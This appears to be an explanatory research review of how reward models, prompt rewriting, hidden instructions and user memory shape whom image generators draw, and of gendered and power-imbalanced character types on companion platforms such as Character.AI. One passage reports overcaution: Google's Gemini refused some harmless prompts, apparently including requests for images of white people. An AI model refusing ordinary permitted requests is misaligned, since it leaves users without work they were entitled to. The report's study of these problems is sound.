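The researchers then measured each reward model's preference on generated pictures of men and women doing the same things, and used each one to tune the same video model. The video prompts named an ethnicity and an activity, such as an East Asian person baking cookies, but no gender. They also built two reward models from 2.94 million pairs of pictures, plus some ordinary preference data. In the pairs, the picture of the man was always labelled as preferred for one model, and the picture of the woman for the other.

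The table also shows each gender balance score as a share of men. The score gap is the average score for men minus the average score for women, in standard deviations.

| Reward model used for tuning | Score gap | Gender balance score of the videos | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |
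| built to prefer men | +1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| built to prefer women | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

Every change went in the same direction as the gap. The two purpose-built reward models are especially strong evidence, because the researchers changed only which gender was preferred, and the generator's output shifted towards that gender. Preference tuning can therefore make a model depict more men or more women, depending on the reward.

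The sizes of the effects are harder to explain, because HPSv2.1 preferred women only slightly yet lowered the share of men more than the reward model built to prefer women. HPSv2.1 may reward something that appears more often in pictures of women. Attractiveness is an obvious candidate, since it had a correlation of 0.68 with HPSv2.1's scores in Mannering and colleagues' test, but this is a guess because Cai and colleagues did not measure it. The preference gaps also come from still pictures by another generator, and HPSv2.1 may have responded differently to video frames.

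Even after tuning with the reward model built to prefer women, about two thirds of the videos still showed men. Cai and colleagues chose a one-sided reward to counteract a generator that produced 90% men. They suggest adjusting the mix of training pairs to find a better balance, but did not test intermediate mixtures. They also caution that the same method could be used to deliberately exclude a group.

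The result can't be predicted from the reward model's name alone. T2V-Turbo-V1, a released video model, used HPSv2.1 and two other rewards, and the share of men in its videos rose from 88% to 92%. InstructVideo used HPSv2.0, and its share rose from 74% to 76%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Tuning also made people's appearance steadier within each video. Software assigned the same ethnicity to every sampled frame in 57% of the videos before tuning and 83% after tuning with HPSv2.1. Viewers would probably prefer a face that does not change partway through, but stereotyped characters also become more consistent.

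### Did tuning make the videos less White?

Cai and colleagues also tested prompts that named an activity but no ethnicity. They concluded that HPSv2.1 reduced the over-representation of White people, but their figures do not support this. They report each group's deviation, which is its share of the videos minus an equal share. For White people, the deviation fell from 0.64 to 0.43, which indicates an improvement only if the equal share is the same in both cases.

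The paper's equal share of one seventh, for seven ethnic groups, cannot be right for these results. It would give Black people, whose deviation before tuning is −0.238, a negative share (−0.238 + 0.143 = −0.095). Each model's deviations add up to zero across the groups that appeared in its videos, so the equal share must be one divided by the number of those groups. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, adds that equal share back to the deviation.

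| Tuning | Groups that appeared | White deviation | Equal share | White share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.6405 | 0.25 | 89.0% |
| HPSv2.0 | 2 | 0.3667 | 0.50 | 86.7% |
| HPSv2.1 | 2 | 0.4286 | 0.50 | 92.9% |
| PickScore | 5 | 0.6833 | 0.20 | 88.3% |

These shares correspond almost exactly to 374, 364, 390 and 371 of the 420 videos expected from 42 prompts with ten videos each, which is good evidence that the calculation recovers the original counts. The paper's appendix lists somewhat different deviations and groups, but they convert to nearly the same White shares.

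With HPSv2.1, the White share rose by about four percentage points. With two sets of 420 videos, a difference that large could just barely be due to chance, and the changes with HPSv2.0 and PickScore could easily be. The same correction removes the apparent drop in T2V-Turbo-V1, where the White share stayed at 89%. The range of other people did change. After tuning with either version of HPS, almost everyone who did not look White looked Middle Eastern.

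### Where the studies disagree on ethnicity

The studies have conflicting findings about both the reward models and their effect on pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS generally ranks White people highest. Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 scored White people slightly below the average for seven groups. HPSv2.0 gave its highest scores to Middle Eastern people, and HPSv2.1 to Latino people. The two tests used different pictures and prompts. Cai and colleagues used scenes of everyday activities, while Abdel Magid and colleagues used faces and people at work, with prompts about jobs and character traits.

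Optimising pictures one at a time turned 89.2% of the non-White people White, but tuning a video model with HPS had a much smaller effect. The same rate of change would have raised the White share in the videos to about 99%, but it was 87% with HPSv2.0 and 93% with HPSv2.1. Tuning a generator with a penalty or limited training is a gentler intervention than optimising each picture separately, so the 89.2% is best read as the result of strong optimisation from rare starting points. The face-only model that Mannering and colleagues tuned with PickScore moved towards White faces, whereas the video model tuned with PickScore hardly changed. However, 89% of the people in that model's videos were already White, which left little room for an increase.

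Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested whether scoring models favour lighter or darker skin when the rest of the picture is identical. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in 210 real photographs and 54 generated pictures. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor strongly favoured darker skin in the generated pictures but not in the photographs, where it scored the unaltered version near the top and scored changes in either direction lower. Results for the other three models, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, also did not carry over reliably from generated faces to real ones.

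In the photographs, choosing the best-scoring of four versions made skin slightly lighter with HPSv2 and slightly darker with PickScore. Both shifts were much smaller than the difference between two neighbouring Fitzpatrick types. Xu points out that perceived ethnicity also depends on hair and facial features, so these results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. The skin-tone results do suggest that any preference for White people involves more than light skin, and they are a reason for caution about the rankings by ethnicity, which also come from generated pictures.

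Tuning does not have to narrow the range of people a model draws. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a reward designed for variety made the people drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev more ethnically diverse. Image quality stayed about the same in FLUX.1-dev.

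## Can wording, user identity or hidden instructions change whom an image generator draws?

After training and tuning, a generator's output still depends on the text it receives. That text can combine the user's words with instructions from the company and facts about the user. Researchers have tested the effects of wording and instructions fairly well, but have barely tested those of facts about the user.

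An explicit request usually works. Early versions of Stable Diffusion followed the gender stated in a training caption 98% of the time. Most known failures involve requests that go against a strong stereotype or preference. Examples include Bianchi and colleagues' "white poor person" and the "unattractive" faces that became attractive when researchers optimised for reward.

Wording that states no demographic attribute can still change who appears, as the reversal between "a human being" and "someone" showed. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a language model to write prompts that leave gender, ethnicity or age open, and searches for those that still produce mostly one group.

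### What a language model adds to the prompt

Park and colleagues tested whether generators have stronger defaults when they use a language model with a hidden system prompt to read the user's prompt. They compared four models that use older text encoders (two versions each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1) with four that use a language model (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2).

They used four prompts for each of 256 occupations. One named only the job, one added an attribute such as "female", one added both an attribute and an activity, and one was a long description written by a language model. Each model made ten pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model labelled the people's gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score is 0 if every group has an equal share and 1 if all the pictures show the same group. It leaves out any attribute stated in the prompt. With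 only ten pictures, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.3 by chance, rather than 0.

The models that include a language model had higher average scores for all four kinds of prompt. But they also differ from the others in training data and tuning, and the ranking depends on how the pictures are labelled. When GPT-4o labelled the pictures, FLUX.1-Kontext, which has an older encoder, scored 0.886 and SANA scored 0.859. With different age bands, SANA scored slightly lower than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

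Changing only the system prompt is a better test of hidden instructions. The default system prompts contain almost nothing about people. Qwen-Image's is an instruction to give details such as colour, shape, size and texture, and SANA's is an instruction to write an enhanced prompt with vivid visual detail. A language model that has to add detail may also add a gender or an age. When Park and colleagues removed the system prompt, the embeddings of job titles became less strongly associated with gendered words.

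They also had the language model write descriptions of the neutral prompts. These often contained gendered words, but far fewer did without the system prompt. The descriptions agreed with the pictures on demographic attributes 64% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two unrelated sources that each produce men 70% of the time would agree on gender in 58% of cases.

The pictures themselves changed much less. The table gives the bias scores for prompts that name only a job.

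| What the researchers changed | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (default system prompt) | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| removed the system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| used a fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| rewrote the user's prompt for fairness | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| wrote a new system prompt for each request (FairPro) | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the scores by only 0.010 to 0.014. Default system prompts therefore seem to cause little of the skew in these two models, even though they clearly affect the embeddings. The study used a single run and gives no margins of error, so differences this small could be due to chance.

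FairPro, Park and colleagues' proposed fix, had a larger effect. Before each picture, the language model reads the user's prompt, identifies stereotypes that might appear, and writes a new system prompt to counter them. The generator then uses that system prompt with the user's original request. Attributes the user stated should stay the same, while the others vary. The extra step adds about 1.6 seconds per picture.

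The fixed fairness instruction, which was not adapted to the user's prompt, made the scores slightly worse. This suggests that an instruction has to identify what a particular request leaves unspecified, rather than just call for fairness in general.

Even FairPro leaves most of the skew in place. Across all four kinds of prompt, Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816. That is roughly a change from 95 pictures in 100 showing the same gender to 87, assuming the score is the usual straight-line distance from equal shares across three gender labels and almost no picture gets the third label. The age score barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.958. With FairPro, SANA's pictures matched their prompts slightly less well, while Qwen-Image's matched equally well.

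### When rewriting fills in the person

Prompt rewriting can add a gender or an age to a request. Park and colleagues used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write their long prompts, and it often filled in attributes that the short prompt had left open.

| Neutral prompt | Part of the expanded version |
|---|---|
| a credit analyst | "a young woman in her late twenties" |
| a home health aide | "a professional woman in her late 40s" |
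| a cab driver | "golden light on his weathered face" |
| an agricultural scientist | "a middle-aged man with a neatly trimmed beard and glasses" |

Other expansions left gender open or only hinted at it. The accountant was called "they" but wore a tie, and the actor was named John Doe. Once in the prompt, such details work like any other explicit request, which the generator usually follows.

Long prompts also made the pictures more uniform in models that do not use a language model. When another vision-language model labelled the pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's bias score rose from 0.773 for plain job titles to 0.861 for the expanded versions. However, all ten pictures came from the same expanded text. The test probably overstates the effect in products that rewrite each request afresh, because they might describe a woman one time and a man the next.

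Stating one attribute can also narrow the others. Prompts for "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. Under the same alternative labelling, SANA's ethnicity score rose from 0.773 for plain job titles to 0.881 when the prompt stated one other attribute, and Qwen-Image's rose from 0.725 to 0.828. The age scores fell slightly. So a user who asks for a woman will usually get one, but the women may be less varied than expected.

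*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found no user controls over prompt rewriting. It also found that GPT-Image translated some non-English prompts into English during rewriting and left others in the original language. The prompt's language can change who appears in the image, so this hidden translation may too.

### Company instructions to add variety

Companies have also used hidden steps to make their pictures more diverse. In July 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that it had changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts like "firefighter", which describe a person without giving race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

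The announcement gives neither the underlying percentages nor the method. If "12 times" compares two percentages, users can have said this at most about 8% of the time before the change, because 12 × 8.3% is about 100%. That is consistent with the earlier pictures being very uniform, but it doesn't show how varied the new ones were. NBC News' *No quick fix* reports that some testers complained that DALL-E 2 followed their prompts less accurately after the change, and that they suspected the diversity technique. These were individual examples, so they don't establish the cause.

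The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people generated in an early trial were mostly white, young and female. ChatGPT already rewrote vague requests before passing them to the generator, so OpenAI tuned its instructions to add more diverse descriptions of people. Early versions sometimes overcorrected, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human.

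OpenAI scored several versions on how well they followed its guidelines for rewriting prompts. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step, using a language model trained for the purpose, raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but they suggest that the second rewriting step improved compliance much more than tuning the instructions did.

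Google's attempt failed more publicly, and in February 2024 the company paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini appeared to refuse requests for images of white people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning used hidden instructions, further training or both.

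Any blanket rule of this kind would have the same problem. Suppose a system adds varied ethnicities whenever a prompt does not state one. It would treat "a person walking a dog" and "a German soldier in 1943" the same way, even though the historical setting limits the plausible ethnicities for the soldier. The system should add variety only when the context also leaves ethnicity open.

Context can't always override variety either, because a model may treat a stereotype as context. "The founding fathers" refers to particular people, but "a software developer" could be anyone, even if most developers in the training pictures are men. A system has to distinguish facts about a specific group from patterns that are merely common. FairPro's request-by-request approach might help, but its main benchmark tests occupations, not historical scenes.

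By 2025, OpenAI was measuring both kinds of error. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compared DALL-E 3 with the new generator built into GPT-4o, using open prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor".

| Pictures of individuals | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 pictures | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts with more than one race in 20 pictures | 52% | 85% |
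| Matched expected attributes on prompts with only one right answer | 92% | 97% |

The pictures became more varied in ethnicity while historical errors became less common, so variety and accuracy do not necessarily conflict. Gender variety improved much less, and for 54% of prompts GPT-4o still drew the same gender 20 times in a row. GPT-4o's generator is a different kind of model from DALL-E 3, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from hidden instructions.

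The historical test also covers only prompts with one expected answer. A prompt such as "a surgeon in 1950" is harder because most but not all surgeons then were men. If a user explicitly requests an attribute, OpenAI expects the model to include it even when the result is historically inaccurate.

OpenAI's more recent reports, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, include no demographic evaluation, so they don't show whether these improvements lasted.

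### Naming an audience

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a prompt asks for an object "for women", "for elderly" people or for another group. Its method, SODA, compares these pictures with those from a prompt that names only the object. All the prompts asked for one product and no people.

The study tested five models (GPT Image 1, Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL) on eight objects, including cars, laptops, sofas and teddy bears. Each model made 20 pictures of each object with no audience specified and 20 for each of nine audiences, 8,000 in total. GPT-4o then labelled eight features of each picture, such as the object's colour and style.

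Naming an audience for an object often produced a stereotype. The cars for men were mostly sedans, while those for women were compacts or hatchbacks. FLUX.2 made every laptop for women rose gold. GPT Image made every teddy bear for Black people chocolate brown. When asked for a "cup for women", Imagen and FLUX.2 produced menstrual cups. Qwen-Image sometimes printed faces of the named group on the objects, even though the prompt asked for no people.

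Choi and colleagues measured how much an object's features changed when the prompt named an audience for it. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of pictures have the same mix of features and 1 when they have none in common. The average change was smallest for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234), and largest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). A car or sofa generated with no audience named therefore looks most like one for middle-aged or white people.

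The paper also describes the default as male, but the evidence for that is weaker. The average shift for men was 0.266, close to that for Asian people (0.269). In FLUX.2, objects generated without a specified audience were closer to those generated for women (0.286) than to those generated for men (0.317).

Choi and colleagues also report 852 cases, or 26.6%, in which all 20 pictures shared the same value for a feature. The percentage implies about 3,200 cases in total, which is the number of combinations of model, object, prompt and feature, so it appears to include prompts with no audience and features such as the colour of the background and whether it contains text. Twenty pictures without background text would count as uniform without showing a stereotype. The rose gold laptops are real examples, but the 26.6% does not measure how often such stereotypes occur.

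Asking the models to avoid stereotypes had mixed results. The researchers added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts for cars and sofas in three models.

| Model | Change in differences between audiences | Change in uniformity within an audience |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image 1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

The differences between audiences shrank in every model. But GPT Image and Qwen-Image also repeated designs more often, so cars for men and women became more alike partly because there was less variety overall. The changes in uniformity were not statistically significant across the three models, and the researchers had chosen some of the most extreme cases, which tend to look milder when retested. The result is still a warning for audits of images of people, because a model can treat two groups equally by drawing the same stereotype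 for both.

### What the system knows about the user

A user's way of writing can reveal something about who they are. *DrawL* (Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts in mainstream American English with versions that used grammar from dialects associated with marginalised groups. Changing only the sentence structure systematically shifted the skin tone and gender of the people in the pictures.

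This is the most direct evidence that implied identity can change whom a generator draws. But the identity cue was in the prompt itself, so the result does not show what happens when a system gets information about the user from elsewhere. Williams and colleagues leave open whether the shift is harmful, expected or even desirable, since some users may want pictures that reflect their community and others may not want the system to infer their identity.

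Account memory gives an image generator much more information about the user. In April 2025, ChatGPT became able to use a user's past chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison described uploading a photograph of a dog and asking ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture also included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", Willison's home town, which he had not mentioned in the request.

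When asked why, ChatGPT said Willison had mentioned being there before. A chatbot's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, but the summary of Willison's past chats did include the town and a fondness for pelicans. ChatGPT adds such a summary to the context of every new chat, according to an investigation that Willison cites. The sign disappeared when Willison asked ChatGPT to remove it, so an explicit request overrode the remembered detail.

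In this case, memory probably added a sign to the picture, but this isn't evidence that it can change a person's gender or ethnicity. ChatGPT also had the name on Willison's account and the country Willison was in. These could influence the gender or ethnicity a language model specifies when it describes "a person" for the generator to draw.

In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI said it eventually aims to make pictures from open prompts more specific to the user's location, and that users can change the defaults through their personalisation settings. It gave no results showing how much location or settings changed the people in the pictures.

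An uploaded photograph can be an explicit instruction or only a hint about what the user might want. If a user uploads a portrait and asks for a different background, the person's appearance is part of the request. A selfie is only a hint if the user uploads it and later asks for "a person" in the same chat. The dog picture, with its unrequested town sign, provides little evidence about either case.

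Studies of written answers suggest that a user's implied identity can affect a model's response, and that models do not always follow the identity a user states. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that the language model OLMo often mentioned books, films and health risks associated with Black people, even to users who had said they belonged to a different group. Llama sometimes answered in Spanish when users said they were Hispanic. A similar model that rewrote image prompts might add such assumptions, but these tests did not involve pictures.

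Researchers have also built systems that deliberately adapt images to the user. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) changed the same starting prompts to suit different people's predicted tastes. Pictures for younger users had more saturated colours, and one user's had darker lighting. The paper highlights differences in style, not in the demographics of the people shown.

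### The test that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether memory, a stated identity, location or an earlier photograph changes whom ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar product draws for a neutral prompt. In such a test, researchers would send the same prompt from many accounts and vary only one fact about the user.

For example, researchers could set up three groups of accounts: one where the user has mentioned being a Black woman in a past message, one where the user has mentioned being a white man, and one with no personal information. They would request hundreds of pictures from each group and have people label them without knowing which account they came from. In other groups, they could test the effect of a name, a location or an uploaded photograph. They could also ask for "a Black woman" directly, to compare an implied identity with an explicit request.

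Researchers would need about 390 pictures from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% women at the usual significance level. They would also need a prompt that doesn't already produce almost all women or almost all men. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 99% of the time for "a person", so a profile that made women more common could barely raise that share.

Memory also complicates testing because each test request becomes part of the account's history. Willison had to repeat an experiment on guessing a photograph's location after realising that the town was already in ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. Researchers would therefore need to restore each account to the same state before every request, or use a new account each time. Where a product reveals its rewritten prompt, they should save it, since it would show whether the user's identity had been added to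 the text before the picture was generated.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) offers a partial model for such a study. Participants pasted the same 13 questions into their own ChatGPT accounts with memory switched on. Using image requests instead would show how much pictures vary among real users. But real accounts differ in many ways at once, so researchers would still need the artificial profiles to identify which fact about a user changed the picture.

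## Which characters do companion platforms offer, and who creates them?

On companion platforms, someone has usually described the character before the chat begins. On Character.AI, this is typically another user. In apps such as Replika, the company sets the options and the user picks from them. Elon Musk's company xAI wrote the girlfriend and boyfriend characters for its chatbot Grok.

Character.AI is the best studied of these platforms. The two large studies of its characters used data from 2024 and 2025, before the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. The company announced bankruptcy in October 2026 and said in early December that a buyer had won the platform at auction.

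### What people write on Character.AI

A user creates a character by filling in a form that requires only a name and a greeting, which opens each new chat. Optional fields hold a tagline, a short description and up to 32,000 characters of further instructions. These fields make up the character definition. Other users can find and chat with the character unless its creator changes the privacy setting.

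Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected text that users had written for 5,761,412 characters. They started from a list of characters that the site published, then found more on the creators' pages. They drew two English-language samples for close study. The popular sample combined the 1,000 characters with the most messages and the 1,000 with the most likes, for a total of 1,468 different characters. The random sample had 1,000 characters. The median popular character had about 29 million interactions, compared with about 800 for the median random character.

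The researchers classified the relationships themselves and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to extract basic facts such as gender and age. Claude's gender labels matched human labels for 93% of the characters whose definitions indicated a gender.

| What the definition includes | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| an intimate relationship, or a clear hint of one | 63% | 51% |
| unequal power between character and user | 26% | 16% |
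| jealous, possessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| a school setting | 20% | 14% |
| the mafia or other organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| a character from existing fiction or another fandom | 39% | 57% |
| a man (of definitions that indicate gender) | 87% | 79% |
| a woman (of definitions that indicate gender) | 17% | 24% |

The last two rows add up to more than 100% because some definitions describe several people. Gender is missing from 12% of the popular definitions and 24% of the random ones. About 77% of all popular definitions and 60% of all random ones include a man.

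Some of these categories are broader than they sound. The "intimate" category includes marriages, secret crushes and characters who are just described as flirty. "Violence" covers a boyfriend who slaps the user, but also a bodyguard who would kill to protect them and a soldier described as ruthless, so the 22% includes characters who don't abuse the user. Unequal power can come from money, social rank or physical strength, and it usually favours the character. In one popular example, the K-pop singer Jungkook is a chief executive and the user is his assistant.

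The study does not report power or possessiveness separately for men and women, so the table does not quite show that the popular characters are dominant men. Men are so common, though, that they probably make up most of the dominant characters too. For a direct comparison, Kieserman and colleagues cite a thesis by David Laufer, which covered only a handful of the site's most popular characters and found that the male ones were typically dominant, cold and possessive, while the female ones were caring or comforting.

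Ages are much less certain than genders, because only 23% of the popular definitions and 16% of the random ones state an age. Of the popular ones that do, 44% include someone aged 18 to 25, 37% include someone older, and 21% include someone aged 13 to 17. Of the random ones that do, 28% include someone aged 13 to 17.

In the popular sample, 344 character definitions state an age, and 21% of those characters are underage. That is about 72 characters, or 5% of the whole sample, which contradicts the paper's discussion section, where an "overwhelming majority" of characters are described as explicitly underage. The true share may be higher than 5%, because many characters are at school and the count left out ages that are known only from the original book, game or series.

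### What people write and what people use

The random sample shows roughly what authors write, and the popular sample shows what users spend time on. About half of what authors write is already romantic, so romance is only moderately more common among the popular characters. Possessiveness and violence are about twice as common in the popular sample, and organised crime is more than twice as common. Women and characters from existing fiction are less common among the popular characters.

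These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The obvious explanation is that users prefer dangerous, possessive men, but the gaps could also partly reflect how much authors write. Popular definitions seem to be more detailed. They more often state a gender, age, ethnicity and sexuality, and a detailed definition gives researchers more chances to find a jealous or violent trait. A definition that only names a game character may leave the temperament to the model, even if players know that character as a killer.

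Popularity also depends on what a site shows its users. The other large study, *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026), found that 1.6% of characters accounted for over 80% of all interactions. Some of those characters may have appeared on the home page or had a creator with many followers. Neither study can separate users' tastes from this kind of exposure.

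Definitions also don't show how the characters behave, only what their authors wanted. Kieserman and colleagues did not analyse conversations, but they ran a small test of whether the language model uses the definition text at all. They made 40 copies of one character, gave each an age in one of four fields, and asked how old it was. Thirty-nine copies answered correctly and one refused to answer. When the researchers entered different ages in different fields, the answers became inconsistent, and some matched none of the ages given.

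So the model uses every field, but an age is a simple fact to repeat. The researchers leave open whether a character defined as violent becomes violent in a chat.

### What role the user gets

Lee and Joseph studied greetings, partly because character creators rarely filled in the optional fields. Only 33% of the characters in their data had a long description, and 4% had detailed instructions. The greeting also sets the scene for both the user and the model, often by giving the user a role in the story.

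The researchers collected their data between July 2024 and January 2025. They started with authors whose characters appeared on the home page, then visited the accounts those authors followed, and repeated this until they had visited more than two thirds of the accounts they knew of. They took up to five random characters from each account. After they removed very short greetings and those in other languages, 2,135,118 greetings remained. This method probably overrepresents popular characters and active authors.

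To find common themes, Lee and Joseph used software to group greetings with similar content. They first replaced the names in each greeting with a blank marker, so that the software would not group greetings just because they mentioned Harry Potter. When people chose a theme for a greeting from four options or "none of the above", they picked the software's theme 69% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. That is good enough to identify the main themes but not to measure their exact shares.

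One of the most popular themes was trouble with a boyfriend or husband. These men ranged from supportive to jealous to abusive, and the user often had to win the affection of a distant partner. In one group of greetings, the boyfriend would rather play video games. In others, the user had an arranged marriage with a mafia boss or a prince.

The possessive boyfriend was a prominent archetype on the site, but the most popular kind of romance was much more innocent, involving two shy teenagers at school who had not yet become a couple. Many characters served other purposes, such as letting users talk to a "therapist", come out as transgender or receive comfort during an autistic meltdown.

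Lee and Joseph also compared how greetings describe the user and other characters by extracting the words that followed phrases such as "you are" and "he is". Greetings were more likely to describe the user as "alone", "a new student" or "pregnant", and the other characters as "rude", "cold" or a bully.

Two graduate students who did not know the purpose of the study then judged 300 greetings each. The table shows how often they gave each answer.

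| Compared with the other characters, the user is | More | Less | Same or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| powerful | 16.8% | 42.8% | 40.4% |
| feminine | 33.3% | 9.7% | 57.0% |

Greetings are about two and a half times as likely to put the user in a weaker position as in a stronger one. Most don't make clear whether the user is more masculine or more feminine than the other characters, but those that do usually make the user more feminine.

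Both studies found that romance is common and that the user often has less power. Their agreement is more convincing because they used different samples, different parts of the definitions and different methods. However, both studied the same website, and their datasets may share many characters.

Kieserman and colleagues found a power imbalance in only 16% of random definitions, far below Lee and Joseph's figure, but the two studies counted imbalances differently. Lee and Joseph's raters had to compare the user with the character every time, so even a slight difference could count. Kieserman and colleagues counted only definitions that set up unequal positions, such as a boss and an employee.

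### What a companion app shows a new user

Character.AI users can search for a specific kind of character, such as a mafia boss. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined what companion apps show users before they have asked for much. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script through each app, from creating an account to buying a subscription. Others then checked the recordings for stereotypes and sexualised content, among other things.

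They found 55 instances.

| App | Stereotypes about the user | Stereotyped characters | Objectification and erotica | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linky | 3 | 6 | 24 | 33 |
| Paradot | 1 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HiWaifu | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Replika | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Most of Linky's instances involved sexualised women, for example in revealing clothes while cooking or struggling to lift something heavy. Linky also had a category called "Yandere", an anime term for a lover whose devotion becomes obsessive or violent.

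The tester had registered as male and asked to chat with women, which might explain many of these images. But stereotyped and erotic content began to appear before the tester had set any gender preference, so at least some of it was the app's default. Rauh and colleagues do not report how many of the 55 instances appeared that early. They also did not repeat the test with a female account, so it is unknown whether a woman would have seen the same female characters or possessive male ones.

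The totals don't adjust for the number of characters a tester sees. That number is far higher in Linky, which has a large marketplace of characters, than in Replika, which gives each user just one companion. It was also sometimes unclear whether a sexual message in Linky came from a person or a chatbot. The comparison shows how much a new user's experience can differ between apps, but not which app's characters are the most stereotyped on average.

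Linky's marketplace includes characters made by users, but the company decides which ones appear on the opening screen. A platform can therefore be responsible for creating a default even if it writes none of the characters.

An app's store listing may also suggest a type of character before anyone installs it. *Unveiling Chatbot APP Characters* (Yue, 2025) analysed the descriptions of 110 chatbot apps on Google Play and the icons of 33 of them. Some icons showed attractive young women, occasionally with sexualised details such as devil's horns, and those apps typically described the character as a "friend". Words such as "girlfriend" and "boyfriend" were uncommon. Yue picked the icons by hand to cover a range of styles, so the study cannot show how common such icons are.

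### Characters that companies design

Muldoon and Parke (2025) write in *Cruel companionship* that companies often base their companions on the "smart wife", an archetype who is nurturing, always available and keen to avoid conflict. The paper places companions in a line of female-coded technology that includes the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, as well as two earlier chatbots whose makers presented them as young women, Microsoft's Xiaoice and South Korea's Iruda.

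Muldoon and Parke argue that this design helps companies make money. A partner who gives constant care and needs nothing in return encourages attachment, and the company can then charge for greater intimacy. They base this argument on selected examples and cultural theory, and do not count how many company-made companions fit the archetype.

The two romantic characters that xAI created for Grok only partly fit the concept of the "smart wife". Euronews (2025) reported the launch of Ani, a blonde, 22-year-old anime-style woman who would undress to her underwear on command. This sexual obedience fits the concept, but Ani was also emotionally demanding. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* called her possessive, and a fan-style guide, TechDevNotes' *Grok Companion Ani*, describes her as "extremely jealous" and in a "codependent relationship" with the user.

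The company almost certainly chose this personality. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed the instructions behind several characters, including Ani. If those instructions specify jealousy, the jealousy is not a default of the language model, though a user who has not seen them could easily mistake it for one.

xAI drew on romance fiction for its male companion, Valentine. The Independent reported that Musk named as inspirations Edward Cullen, the protective vampire in *Twilight*, and Christian Grey, the controlling billionaire in *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Valentine is therefore a similar type to the chief executives and mafia bosses on Character.AI. xAI chose the archetype, but readers had already made it popular. Grok's companion mode has since disappeared, according to *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026).

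The Chinese social app Soul offers another company-made boyfriend. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) reports interviews with women who used him. One compared him to "a domineering CEO". Another said he had called her "baby" from the start, and some users felt the intimacy came too quickly.

Companies make dominant men as well as compliant women, and users write dominant men too. A character's temperament may therefore depend more on its expected audience than on who creates it, with accommodating women made for men and powerful men made for women. Valentine and Soul's boyfriend would fit this pattern, but Ani's jealousy does not fit it neatly, and a few well-known characters are not enough to establish it.

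### No count of avatar ethnicity

Several audits have measured how often image generators produce a white person from a neutral prompt. No comparable count appears to exist for the avatars that companion platforms offer, and the available figures measure other things.

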